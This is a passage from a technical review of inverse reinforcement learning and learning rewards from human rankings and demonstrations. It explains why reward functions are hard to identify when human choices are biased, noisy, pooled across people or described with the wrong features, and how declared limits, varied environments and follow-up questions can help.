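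The rankings came from the true returns, not from people. To simulate human error, Sestini and colleagues moved 20% of the ranked runs to random positions. The score fell from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in the 3D game. The game is a weak test, because copying also scored 33.8 there and a constant reward scored 33.1.

On a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, TROFI scored a total of 128.4, while copying the demonstrations scored 706.6. The ranking probably did not cause the low score, since using the true reward gave a total of only 124.0. A different offline algorithm raised TROFI's total to 588.3, still below the total for copying.

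## What happens when the assumptions about people or features are wrong?

Every method so far assumes something about how people's preferences lead to their actions or rankings. If that assumption is false, more data doesn't correct the error and can increase the probability a method assigns to the wrong reward function.

### Separating wants from mistakes

The most basic objection to IRL comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They argue that behaviour alone can't show both what a person wants and how that person goes wrong. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting policy. If the robot's owner carries three cups and spills one, the owner may think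 a third cup is worth a spill, or may hate spills and overestimate their own balance.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's policy in every state. Even then, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy, so the problem isn't a shortage of data. Acting on a guess is also risky, and they cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the robot follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

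The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the reward function and the planner. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple:

- The owner wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The owner gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
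- The owner gets −1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these programs is a description of the policy plus a few lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because running any correct planner on its reward function also produces the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.

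Another possible explanation reverses the sign of the true reward and assumes a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer than the true one. For example, an owner who loves spills but is consistently bad at causing them is about as simple as one who dislikes spills and usually avoids them.

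Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a realistic planner has to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include such details. This is plausible, but the shortest description of someone's behaviour might refer to their goals and errors, and then the sensible explanation would be as simple as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity couldn't be used to choose between them, and the mirror-image argument doesn't need the conjecture. That argument does need a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, which seems a mild requirement.

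Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that observation can't establish. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The noisy-choice model with a positive β is one such assumption, since it excludes the owner who loves spills and keeps failing to cause them. But it treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic.

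Other researchers have tried to build more realistic models. Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Skalse and Abate also describe a study by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data before inferring the reward, and had serious practical difficulties. These researchers all accept that some assumption is necessary and look for a better one, so their work does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann.

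### Moving the problem to the ranker

The argument also applies to rankings, because ranking is behaviour too. Under the true weights of 0.6 and −0.8 with β = 1, the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the three pairs in the owner's ranking (B above A, A above C and B above C) multiply to 0.436. The opposite weights, −0.6 and 0.8, give the same product if β = −1, which describes someone who tends to rank things backwards. An owner who has no preferences but habitually lists the runs in this order would also fit the ranking.

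Rankings allow a weaker assumption about people than demonstrations do. The learner only has to assume that people usually recognise the better of two runs, whereas interpreting a demonstration requires a model of how the owner plans and how well they carry a tray. The weaker assumption is easier to defend, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. A learner that uses rankings can therefore still be wrong about the ranker, though this is probably a smaller problem than being wrong about the demonstrator.

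### Attention and default choices

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, works out what this problem looks like for comparisons. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing one option divided by the probability of choosing the other. In Xing's model,

log-odds = η + β × gap

The gap is the difference in value that the person would find between the two options after careful thought. The multiplier β describes how well they attend to this pair. The *default*, η, is a bias towards one option for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as coming second or looking more polished. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that η is zero and that β is the same for every pair.

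An owner who prefers run B to run A 55% of the time has log-odds of 0.2, which could arise in several ways:

| Gap in favour of B | β | Default towards B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | B is slightly better |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | B is much better, but the owner is hardly looking |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | A is better, but the owner leans towards B for another reason |

Asking the owner a thousand more times would measure the 0.2 more precisely but wouldn't show which interpretation is right. Xing proves that the problem is general. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. Even without defaults, any rewards that rank the more popular run higher in every pair can fit the choices, given suitable levels of attention. A larger reward model or more data of the same kind can't fix this, and a prior can only choose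 among explanations that fit equally well.

The theorem is so strong partly because it allows a separate default and β for each pair. Reasonable restrictions on these would recover some information. For example, showing every pair in both orders reverses any default that comes from position, so averaging the two log-odds cancels it. Averaging wouldn't remove a default toward longer or smoother recordings.

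Uneven attention can also put the runs in the wrong order. In an example adapted from Xing, runs X, Y and Z are worth 2, 1 and 0. Y and Z follow the same route, so people easily see which is better, while X takes a different route and is hard to compare with either. People prefer X to both Y and Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But if people judge each pair equally often, Y wins 64% of its comparisons and X only 60%. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the run with the most wins first, so it puts Y above X, with fitted rewards of about 1.1 for Y, 1.0 for X and 0 for Z.

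This kind of error is detectable. If each run has a single reward and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must sum to 0. Here they are 0.4 for X over Y, 2.0 for Y over Z and −0.4 for Z over X, which sum to 2.0.

Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the data that no set of scores could explain made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But the effect was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also came from many people and prompts, and pooling them can create loops even if everyone pays attention.

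A second dataset measured attention more directly. It contained 31,854 choices by 25 people, who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap was known. Sensitivity to the gap varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but the time it took carried a little. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Recording them could therefore help to distinguish close decisions from careless ones, though judging angles is much simpler than judging a robot's behaviour.

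### The wrong β, discount factor or environment

If β is wrong by the same factor for every pair, the damage is limited. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an observer who knows a noisy demonstrator's policy exactly. In that case, a wrong β rescales the inferred reward, but the reward still ranks all policies correctly.

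With only a few rankings, β matters more, because it determines how much a mistaken ranking shifts the learner's beliefs. Suppose the owner accidentally ranks A above B, with C still last. Weights of 0.8 and −0.6 explain this ranking better than the true weights do. The odds in favor of these wrong weights are 1.2 to 1 if the learner assumes β = 1, but 7.4 to 1 if it assumes β = 10.

When a person is less attentive, which the model represents as a lower β, more comparisons are also needed to tell which of two options is better. Xing gives a lower bound on the number of independent judgements required. For a gap of 0.2 and an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is 82 judgements if β is 1 and 325, about four times as many, if β is 0.5.

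Errors about other parts of the model can be much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, or if the learner has slightly wrong transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one on their distance scale from 0 to 1. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal.

Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. If a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it can't rule out rewards shaped with that factor. When the true factor is 0.901, the shaping no longer cancels exactly. A potential of 1,000 leaves an error of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 per step, which could be as large as the rewards.

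Assuming the wrong discount factor is a more ordinary error, with less dramatic effects. In the earlier example with two steps worth 0 and 1 and an exit worth 0.7, a person with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the exit. A learner that knows the other rewards but assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that the second step is worth less than 0.78, when it is worth 1. Such mismatches are likely in practice, since Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

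They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. This can happen, for example, when people have weak preferences. With β = 1, an owner with weights of 0.006 and −0.008 prefers run B to run A 50.05% of the time, and an owner with the opposite weights prefers it 49.95% of the time. An error of 0.1 percentage points is enough to reverse the inferred reward.

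These theorems describe worst cases over very broad sets of reward functions. A sensible prior can exclude enormous potentials, and a posterior based on limited data should stay wide when the preferences are weak. But no amount of data corrects a wrong discount factor. Bayesian REX avoids the problem with transition probabilities because it infers rewards from rankings without using those probabilities. It instead assumes that people judge a run by adding up its rewards.

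### When people judge by regret

People may instead judge behaviour by how much better it could have been. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a model based on *regret*. The regret of a step is the best return available from the current state minus the best return still available after the chosen action, including that step's reward. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps. In this model, people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

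*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the difference with a task in which every step has a reward of −1. Suppose one clip shows a robot walking two steps towards its goal, and another shows it walking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a person who adds up rewards would be indifferent. But each step away has a regret of 2, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. The clips' regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and with β = 1 the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time. That seems closer to what most people would do.

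Knox and colleagues report that the regret model described human preferences better than summed reward did, and that the rewards learned with it performed better.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes that they add up rewards, the reward it learns for each step will be the negative of that step's regret. In the example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2. This is a potential-shaped version of the true reward, with the best available return as the potential. The best policies therefore stay the same in that environment, but the learned reward can mislead if the discount factor or the effect of an action changes. If the learner also rescales its rewards to between 0 and 1, as T-REX did for Atari, a step towards the goal earns 1 and a step away earns 0, so a robot could earn more by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal.

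The two models differ less for complete runs. If all the runs start in the same state and nothing happens by chance, the regret of a complete run is the best possible return minus the run's own return, so both models rank the runs in the same order. The choice of model therefore matters less for the household owner, who watches whole runs, than for someone who judges short clips. T-REX trains on clips, but it takes their labels from rankings of whole runs.

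With the regret model, the learner needs to know the best available return under every candidate reward function, which brings back the planning that Bayesian REX avoids. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with and so much research uses it. As an alternative, Knox and colleagues suggest designing the interface to nudge people to judge in the way the model assumes.

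### Rankings from people with different aims

The rankings so far have come from one person, but researchers often pool rankings from several people. Suppose the robot's owner has a housemate with exactly the opposite weights, −0.6 for a cup and 0.8 for a spill. If each supplies half the comparisons, every pair splits 50–50. The learner infers that neither person cares about cups or spills, though both do.

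Full rankings contain more information. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the noisy-choice model for whole lists, the owner usually ranks run C last and the housemate usually ranks it first. In the pooled lists, C comes in the middle only 14% of the time, compared with a third of the time if both people were indifferent.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use this information to learn several reward functions at once. In their model, each ranking comes from one of M people or aims, with unknown proportions α₁ to α_M:

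P(ranking) = Σ αₘ × P(ranking | reward function m)

Their method samples both the reward functions and the proportions with Markov chain Monte Carlo. It doesn't need to know who gave which ranking.

Even unlimited pairwise comparisons can't always separate the aims. Myers and colleagues prove that unlimited rankings of K runs are enough to separate M aims, apart from exceptional cases, if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark means factorial. Rankings of six runs are therefore enough for two aims, and rankings of eight runs are enough for up to six.

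In a simulation, 100 pairs of people with different random weights answered 15 questions, ranking six runs for each. The error of a model with two reward functions fell with more answers. The median error of a model with one reward function hardly changed, and its average error rose, mostly because of pairs whose aims were very different.

Myers and colleagues also tested the method with 24 people, using a spacecraft game. Before each ranking, participants received a random instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the learner didn't see which. With informative questions, the learner needed 9 or 10 rankings to reach results that took 15 with random questions. But it had to know in advance that there were two aims, and each inferred reward function can still be ambiguous in the ways described earlier.

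One person can also have several aims that conflict. Someone who cares about both speed and safety may be unable to say which of two drives is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* treats "incomparable" as a meaningful answer, whereas existing methods usually discard such pairs. Its model gives each run a separate value for each objective, which makes fitting harder. With two or more objectives, any model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a non-convex loss function, so the fitting process can get stuck at a poor solution.

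### Features that stand in for the real reason

Even if the model of the person is right, the features may be wrong. Suppose the household robot spills a drink every time it crosses a rug, and at no other time. Every run then has as many spills as rug crossings, so a ranking gives evidence only about the sum of their weights. If the prior treats both features alike, the average weights are −0.4 each, half the penalty of −0.8.

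The robot now considers carrying three cups by a new route that avoids the rug but causes one spill. It values this run at 3 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.4, above run B's 1.2, so it takes the new route. The owner values the new run at only 1.0 and would have preferred run B. The posterior can signal the problem here, because the weight for spills remains very uncertain.

If the robot has no feature for spills, it assigns the whole penalty to the rug and becomes more certain with every ranking, with no warning that anything is wrong. It then gives a run with three cups and three spills on the bare floor a value of 1.8, when the owner would give it −0.6. Testing the learned reward on more runs like those already ranked wouldn't reveal the error, since the reward would rank them all correctly.

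Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this kind of error systematically. They found that it got worse with irrelevant features, mistaken preferences, and a learner that couldn't observe everything that mattered. Policies trained on the wrong rewards tended to move into states unlike those in the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

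*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to a known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Agents that train on the true reward can make this mistake too, so it isn't specific to rankings. Adding runs that break the correlation can help, just as a ranked idle clip lowered the estimate for the do-nothing policy in Seaquest. But someone has to suspect the correlation before they know to add, for example, a run with a spill on the bare floor.

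### How a posterior can be confident and wrong

Bayes' rule only compares the candidate explanations with each other, so it doesn't test whether any of them is right. If the true explanation isn't among them, the posterior moves towards whichever candidate predicts the data best, and its spread shrinks as it would if that candidate were correct.

The runs X, Y and Z show how quickly this can happen. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts Y slightly above X. After 10 judgements of each pair in the expected proportions, this fit is only about 2.3 times as likely as the best fit with rewards in the true proportions of 2, 1 and 0. After 100 judgements of each pair, it is about 5,000 times as likely. The extra 270 judgements make the learner much more confident in this fit, even though each person preferred the better run in every pair more often than not.

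A confident posterior also makes the cautious methods less cautious. Value at risk and BROIL both measure risk by how much the sampled reward functions differ. If all the samples share an error, the error doesn't show up as a difference between them, and a dangerous policy can have a high 5th-percentile return.

Checking for loops would catch the error with X, Y and Z, but it would miss some others. Suppose the owner is drawn to longer recordings, and each recording's length adds a fixed amount to its appeal. The log-odds still cancel around every loop, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, and the learner counts the appeal of length as part of the reward. As with the rug, finding the error takes evidence from outside the rankings.

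### Learning a variance for each reward

Some researchers try to make a reward model less confident by having it output a variance along with each reward. Lin and Shin (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, a preprint, do this with ranked runs. Their method, GR-IRL (Gaussian Ranking Inverse Reinforcement Learning), uses a neural network to give every state–action pair a normally distributed reward with mean μ and variance σ². The average of exp(R) for such a reward is exp(μ + σ²/2), so they score each run by

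score = Σ (μ + σ²/2)

and apply the noisy-choice formula to the scores.

This formula can't separate the mean from the variance. A step with a mean of 1 and no variance adds 1 to the score, and so does a step with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The rankings are equally probable either way, but Lin and Shin train the final policy on the mean alone, so the policy would receive a reward of 1 for that step in the first case and 0 in the second. The split between mean and variance must therefore come from something other than the likelihood, such as the network's design or its starting values.

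The formula also gives a run a higher score when its variance is higher. This uncertainty should instead move the predicted probability towards one half, as it does in QVIRL. The mistake comes from averaging the numerator and denominator of the noisy-choice fraction separately, which isn't the same as averaging the fraction.

GR-IRL ranked pairs slightly more accurately than T-REX on three simulated robots, with 99.88% against 99.78% for Hopper, 98.42% against 97.35% for Ant, and 98.67% against 98.42% for HalfCheetah. Lin and Shin report that policies trained on GR-IRL's rewards also performed better. Even if these gains are real, they don't show that the learned variances measure uncertainty. The demonstrators were partly trained programs with clearly different skill levels, and the variances were not used to train the policies.

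Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyse a more standard model, in which two options have normally distributed values with means r₁ and r₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The probability of preferring option 1 is

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution. They prove that pairwise preferences can't fix the overall level of the means or the joint scale of the means and standard deviations. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 76%, and so do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.

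The proof leaves open whether comparisons can show that one option has a larger variance than another. This gives the model an advantage over GR-IRL, where the mean and variance can trade off separately at every step. But pairwise data alone can't determine the absolute variance in either model.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by also asking whether each option is good enough to pass two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an option passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. The mean is then 1, because half the distribution lies above 1. The standard deviation is also 1, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean, and here that point is 0. In their tests on language models, they took these extra labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so any biases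 in those models can enter the learned reward.

Even when estimated correctly, a variance of this kind measures how much people's valuations of the same option differ, whereas the spread of a posterior measures how unsure the learner is about the reward function and shrinks as data accumulate. If two owners disagree about spills, the learner can be certain that they disagree. A robot that treats the variance as its own uncertainty would keep asking questions, even though more answers can't settle the disagreement.

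## What other information can settle the intent?

Rankings don't show how much better one run is than another, and they can't separate features that always occur together. Other kinds of evidence can fill these gaps, but they take extra work from the person who supplies them or the researcher who collects them.

### Declared limits

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes each demonstrator by a declared limit, ε, on how far their return falls below the best possible return, rather than by a rank.

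Suppose runs A, B and C are the only ones the household robot could make, and the weight vector still has length 1. The owner performs run A and declares that it is at most 0.2 worse than the best run. A friend performs run B with a limit of 0.3. Each limit rules out the weights under which that run would be worse than declared:

| Evidence | Directions that remain | Share of the circle |
|---|---|---|
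| Run A, limit 0.2 | 306.9° to 68.6° (through 0°) | 34% |
| Run B, limit 0.3 | 198.9° to 327.2° | 36% |
| Both | 306.9° to 327.2° | 6% |

Both limits are correct, since under the owner's true weights A falls exactly 0.2 short and B is the best run. Every remaining direction rewards deliveries and penalises spills. The two limits left less of the circle than the owner's full ranking of the three runs, which left 20%, because each limit specifies an amount of reward and not just an order.

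In general, the method describes a policy by its visit frequencies d(s, a). These are the shares of its time, with later steps discounted, that it spends taking action a in state s. They add up to 1, and the policy's return, on a matching scale, is each reward times its frequency, summed and written r · d. The rewards are never negative and also add up to 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1. A reward function r is feasible if there is a number v(s) for each state such that

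v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every state and action

(1 − γ) × (average of v over the starting states) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

The first condition makes v at least as high as the best value available from each state. The second requires this upper bound to be no more than εₖ above demonstrator k's return. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a linear programme can search the feasible set. But unlike Bayesian REX, the method needs the transition probabilities, or recordings used in their place.

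### When another demonstrator helps

A new demonstrator shrinks the feasible set exactly when some reward in the current set would make that person's performance worse than their declared limit allows. The paper also gives a simpler test. If the earlier demonstrators visited m state–action pairs between them, and the new one spends a share α of the time on other pairs, the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's declared limit is below α/m.

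The proof uses a reward of 1/m for each of the m pairs the earlier demonstrators visited and 0 for the rest. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α/m. With 100 visited pairs and α = 0.5, the limit would have to be below 0.005. The paper's experiments used a limit of 0.1, which can pass this test only if the earlier demonstrators visited fewer than ten pairs. The exact condition is easier to meet, but checking it means searching the whole feasible set.

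Two theorems bound how misleading the remaining rewards can be. They concern the gap, which is the most that the truly optimal policy falls short under any feasible reward. By the first theorem,

gap ≤ min (Σ |d − d*| + ε)

where d* holds the optimal policy's visit frequencies, and the minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators' frequencies and limits. If some average differs from d* by a total of 0.04 and has a limit of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.09. This bound is useful only if the demonstrators are close to optimal, at least on average.

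The second theorem does not require a near-optimal demonstrator. To exclude a wrong reward, under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, it needs a reference reward under which that policy is optimal and a demonstrator whose shortfall under the reference reward is within δ of the declared limit. The demonstrator must also perform worse relative to the optimal policy under the wrong reward than under the reference reward.

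For example, with δ = 0.05, the policy that is optimal under the reference reward might fall 0.06 short of the optimum under a wrong reward. A demonstrator might be 0.27 behind that policy under the reference reward and 0.28 behind it under the wrong one. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward is then 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34. A declared limit of 0.30 excludes that reward, but a limit of 0.40 does not. If a demonstrator of this kind exists for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ. Poor demonstrators can therefore be enough, but only if their declared limits are nearly exact.

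A gap of zero means that every remaining reward makes the optimal policy optimal, so the imperfect demonstrators have ruled out every reward that one perfect demonstrator would. They can rule out more, because their limits also restrict how far each of them may fall short. Poiani and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that adding suboptimal experts to an optimal one can shrink the feasible set. Even then, a constant reward always remains feasible, and the limits cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which changes every policy's return by the same amount.

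### Where rankings and noisy-choice models keep an error

The paper also proves that two rival methods can remain badly wrong on data that make the first theorem's bound arbitrarily small. One is a maximum-entropy method, which fits a single reward to all the demonstrations using a noisy-choice model and a fixed β for each demonstrator.

This construction has two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always picks the better action, while many bad ones always pick the worse. The bad demonstrators have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing, so they don't affect the feasible-set method's result. The maximum-entropy method treats them as weak evidence for the worse action, and enough of them outweigh the good demonstrator. If β is 5 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, 13 bad ones are enough for the method to assign the worse action a value at least 0.5 higher than the better one.

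The example shows a weakness, but it depends on modeling the bad demonstrators incorrectly. A positive β doesn't fit someone who always picks the worse action, because it assumes better actions are more likely. A β near 0 would also have made the method almost ignore these demonstrators.

The example for rankings uses three actions with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A good demonstrator always picks the first action. Two middling demonstrators pick it 5% of the time and otherwise pick the second, and a bad demonstrator always picks the third. The ranking places each of the other three above the bad demonstrator. T-REX's likelihood is then highest when all the reward is on the second action, because the higher-ranked demonstrator mostly picks that action in two of the three comparisons, and the rewards have to add up to 1.

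This data set never compares the good demonstrator with the middling ones. Adding the two missing comparisons makes the same likelihood put all the reward on the first action, which is correct. The feasible-set method also had an easier task, because the good demonstrator came with a limit of 0, which amounts to labeling it optimal. The construction therefore shows that an incomplete ranking can mislead, but it doesn't show that rankings fail in general.

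### Portals and arithmetic

The paper tests the feasible-set method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which are useful shortcuts to the goal. In the first case, the first demonstrator knows about one portal, the second about two, and so on up to all 20. In the second case, each demonstrator knows about one different portal. Each supplied 100 runs of 40 steps. The table shows how far the optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps:

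| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive because the feasible-set method combined what the demonstrators knew even though none of them was good. A ranking would help little there, since the demonstrators are about equally skilled. The first case has an obvious ranking, but the paper gives no figures for a ranking method. It reports only that such a method did worse than both other methods and needs a ranking that the set-up doesn't assume.

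A constant reward would score a perfect 0 in this table, so the method has to avoid one. It picks the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline known to be poor, such as random behaviour. This is also a comparison, much like Brown and colleagues' ranking of random runs below their optimal demonstrations. The paper also shows how to add comparisons with known margins as further linear constraints. If one demonstrator beats a second by at least 0.1, and the second beats a third by at least 0.2, the reward must separate the best and worst policies by at least 0.3, which rules out a constant reward.

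A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer lists between one and five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The experiment measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The feasible-set method achieved this 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

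Part of this lead probably comes from extra information. The feasible-set method also received a baseline answer for each problem in which every tool was "unknown", which shows that the placeholder is bad. The same placeholder appeared in most of the demonstrations given to the maximum-entropy method, with nothing to mark it as a mistake. Nobody trained a model to produce answers using the learned scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores would stay reliable when a model is optimised against them.

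### Where would the limits come from?

Calculating exactly how far a demonstrator falls short requires the best possible return under the true reward, but that reward is what the method is meant to infer. A game score could be used to measure the shortfall, but if the score is available, there is little need for IRL. A more plausible source is the person's record on similar tasks that are scored, if skill carries over.

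In the experiments, every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1, whether they knew one portal or all 20. So the method can work with rough limits, but the experiments don't test limits that people supply. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching performance on validation data, which again requires some independent measure of success.

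A loose limit is safe but less useful. If the owner had declared 0.5 for run A instead of 0.2, the two demonstrations together would have left 9% of the circle. A limit that is too strict can be harmful. If the owner mistakenly declared run A optimal, only directions from 315° to 327.2° would remain. That range excludes the true weights, and every direction in it except 315° ranks A above B, so the robot would conclude that an extra cup is worth a spill.

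Contradictory limits may also go unnoticed. In the general method, a constant reward satisfies any limit, so the feasible set is never empty. Contradictory limits may only shrink it towards rewards that barely distinguish good behaviour from bad. The choice between limits and rankings therefore depends on which judgement people can make reliably. Most people would find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to say how far each falls short of a run they have never seen.

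### Choosing what the person has to decide

A researcher who can change the environment can ask the person to make decisions they have never faced before. Amin and Singh show how much a researcher could learn this way with complete control over where each action leads.

To find the best state, their algorithm pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. A single experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to either the best or the worst state.

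Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and the state in question is worth 0.3. The agent takes a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state but refuses one with a 25% chance, so the value lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further experiment halves the range, again for all states at once. With 100 states, it takes about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 more to find the worst, and another 7 to measure the rest to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision.

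This settles everything except the choice of units. Neither a complete ranking by a perfect judge nor any amount of behaviour in one environment can guarantee that. But it requires an agent that never errs, a researcher who sees the agent's entire policy, and an environment in which any action can lead to any state with any probability. Someone who misjudges gambles would also give misleading answers.

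More realistically, a researcher can choose from only a limited set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. Amin and Singh suggest choosing, for each experiment, the environment that would remove the most volume from the feasible set in the worst case. If the best possible strategy could guarantee a certain reduction in 5 experiments, their rule comes within 1% of the total volume of that guarantee in about 23. The exact calculation is too hard, so they sample candidate environments and rewards.

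Larian and colleagues also choose environments, but their teacher already knows the reward. Here the researcher doesn't know it and has to adapt each experiment to the results of the last.

### Several experts in different circumstances

Sometimes the environments differ without anyone having arranged it. Cao and colleagues proved that two noisily optimal experts with the same reward can determine it up to a constant, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a routine calculation. For each action a, write the two blocks

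I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ

side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the tables of next-state probabilities for the two experts. Stack the results for all the actions into one matrix. With n states, the unknowns are 2n state values, n for each expert. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix, its number of independent rows, is 2n − 1. In 100 random trials with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

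The calculation also shows that if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, no number of experts can determine the reward. The household robot's owner may love sunny days, but adding a bonus for sunshine to their reward changes none of their decisions about cups.

This ambiguity is often harmless, and Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when it is. If watching an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward, any reward that fits the existing experts gives an optimal policy there. In a grid where wind pushed the agent, four experts in different wind conditions were enough to train an optimal agent for other winds, although the reward was still ambiguous.

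Restricting the form of the reward can help settle the intent. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity varied by chance, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to determine the reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two experts were enough to determine it exactly. This restriction requires no extra data, but it only helps if the list of features is right.

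The experts also have to want the same thing and follow the noisy-choice model. Rolland and colleagues point out that the experts could be one person whose circumstances change over time, which makes it easier to believe that they want the same thing.

### One demonstration, then questions

Demonstrations and comparisons can also be used in sequence. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents DemPref, a method that uses a demonstration to find roughly the right region of weights and then asks the person to compare pairs of runs. It chooses each pair so that either answer should remove a large part of the remaining probability.

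In three simulated tasks, they measured how closely the inferred weights matched the true ones after one demonstration and 10 questions. Without the demonstration, the learner needed about 30 questions to do as well in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. Three demonstrations were better than one in the first two tasks but worse with the arm, which is harder to control. They also found that ranking three runs was as informative as picking the best of five.

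DemPref uses a crude rule to learn from a demonstration. It makes each weight vector more probable in proportion to exp(βw · Φ), where Φ is the demonstration's feature totals, and leaves out the denominator that compares the demonstration with the alternatives. For the household robot, a demonstration of run B would raise the weight for cups but give no information about spills, since B has none. DemPref would even treat the spill in a demonstration of run A as something the owner wanted. The questions asked after the demonstration have to correct such errors.

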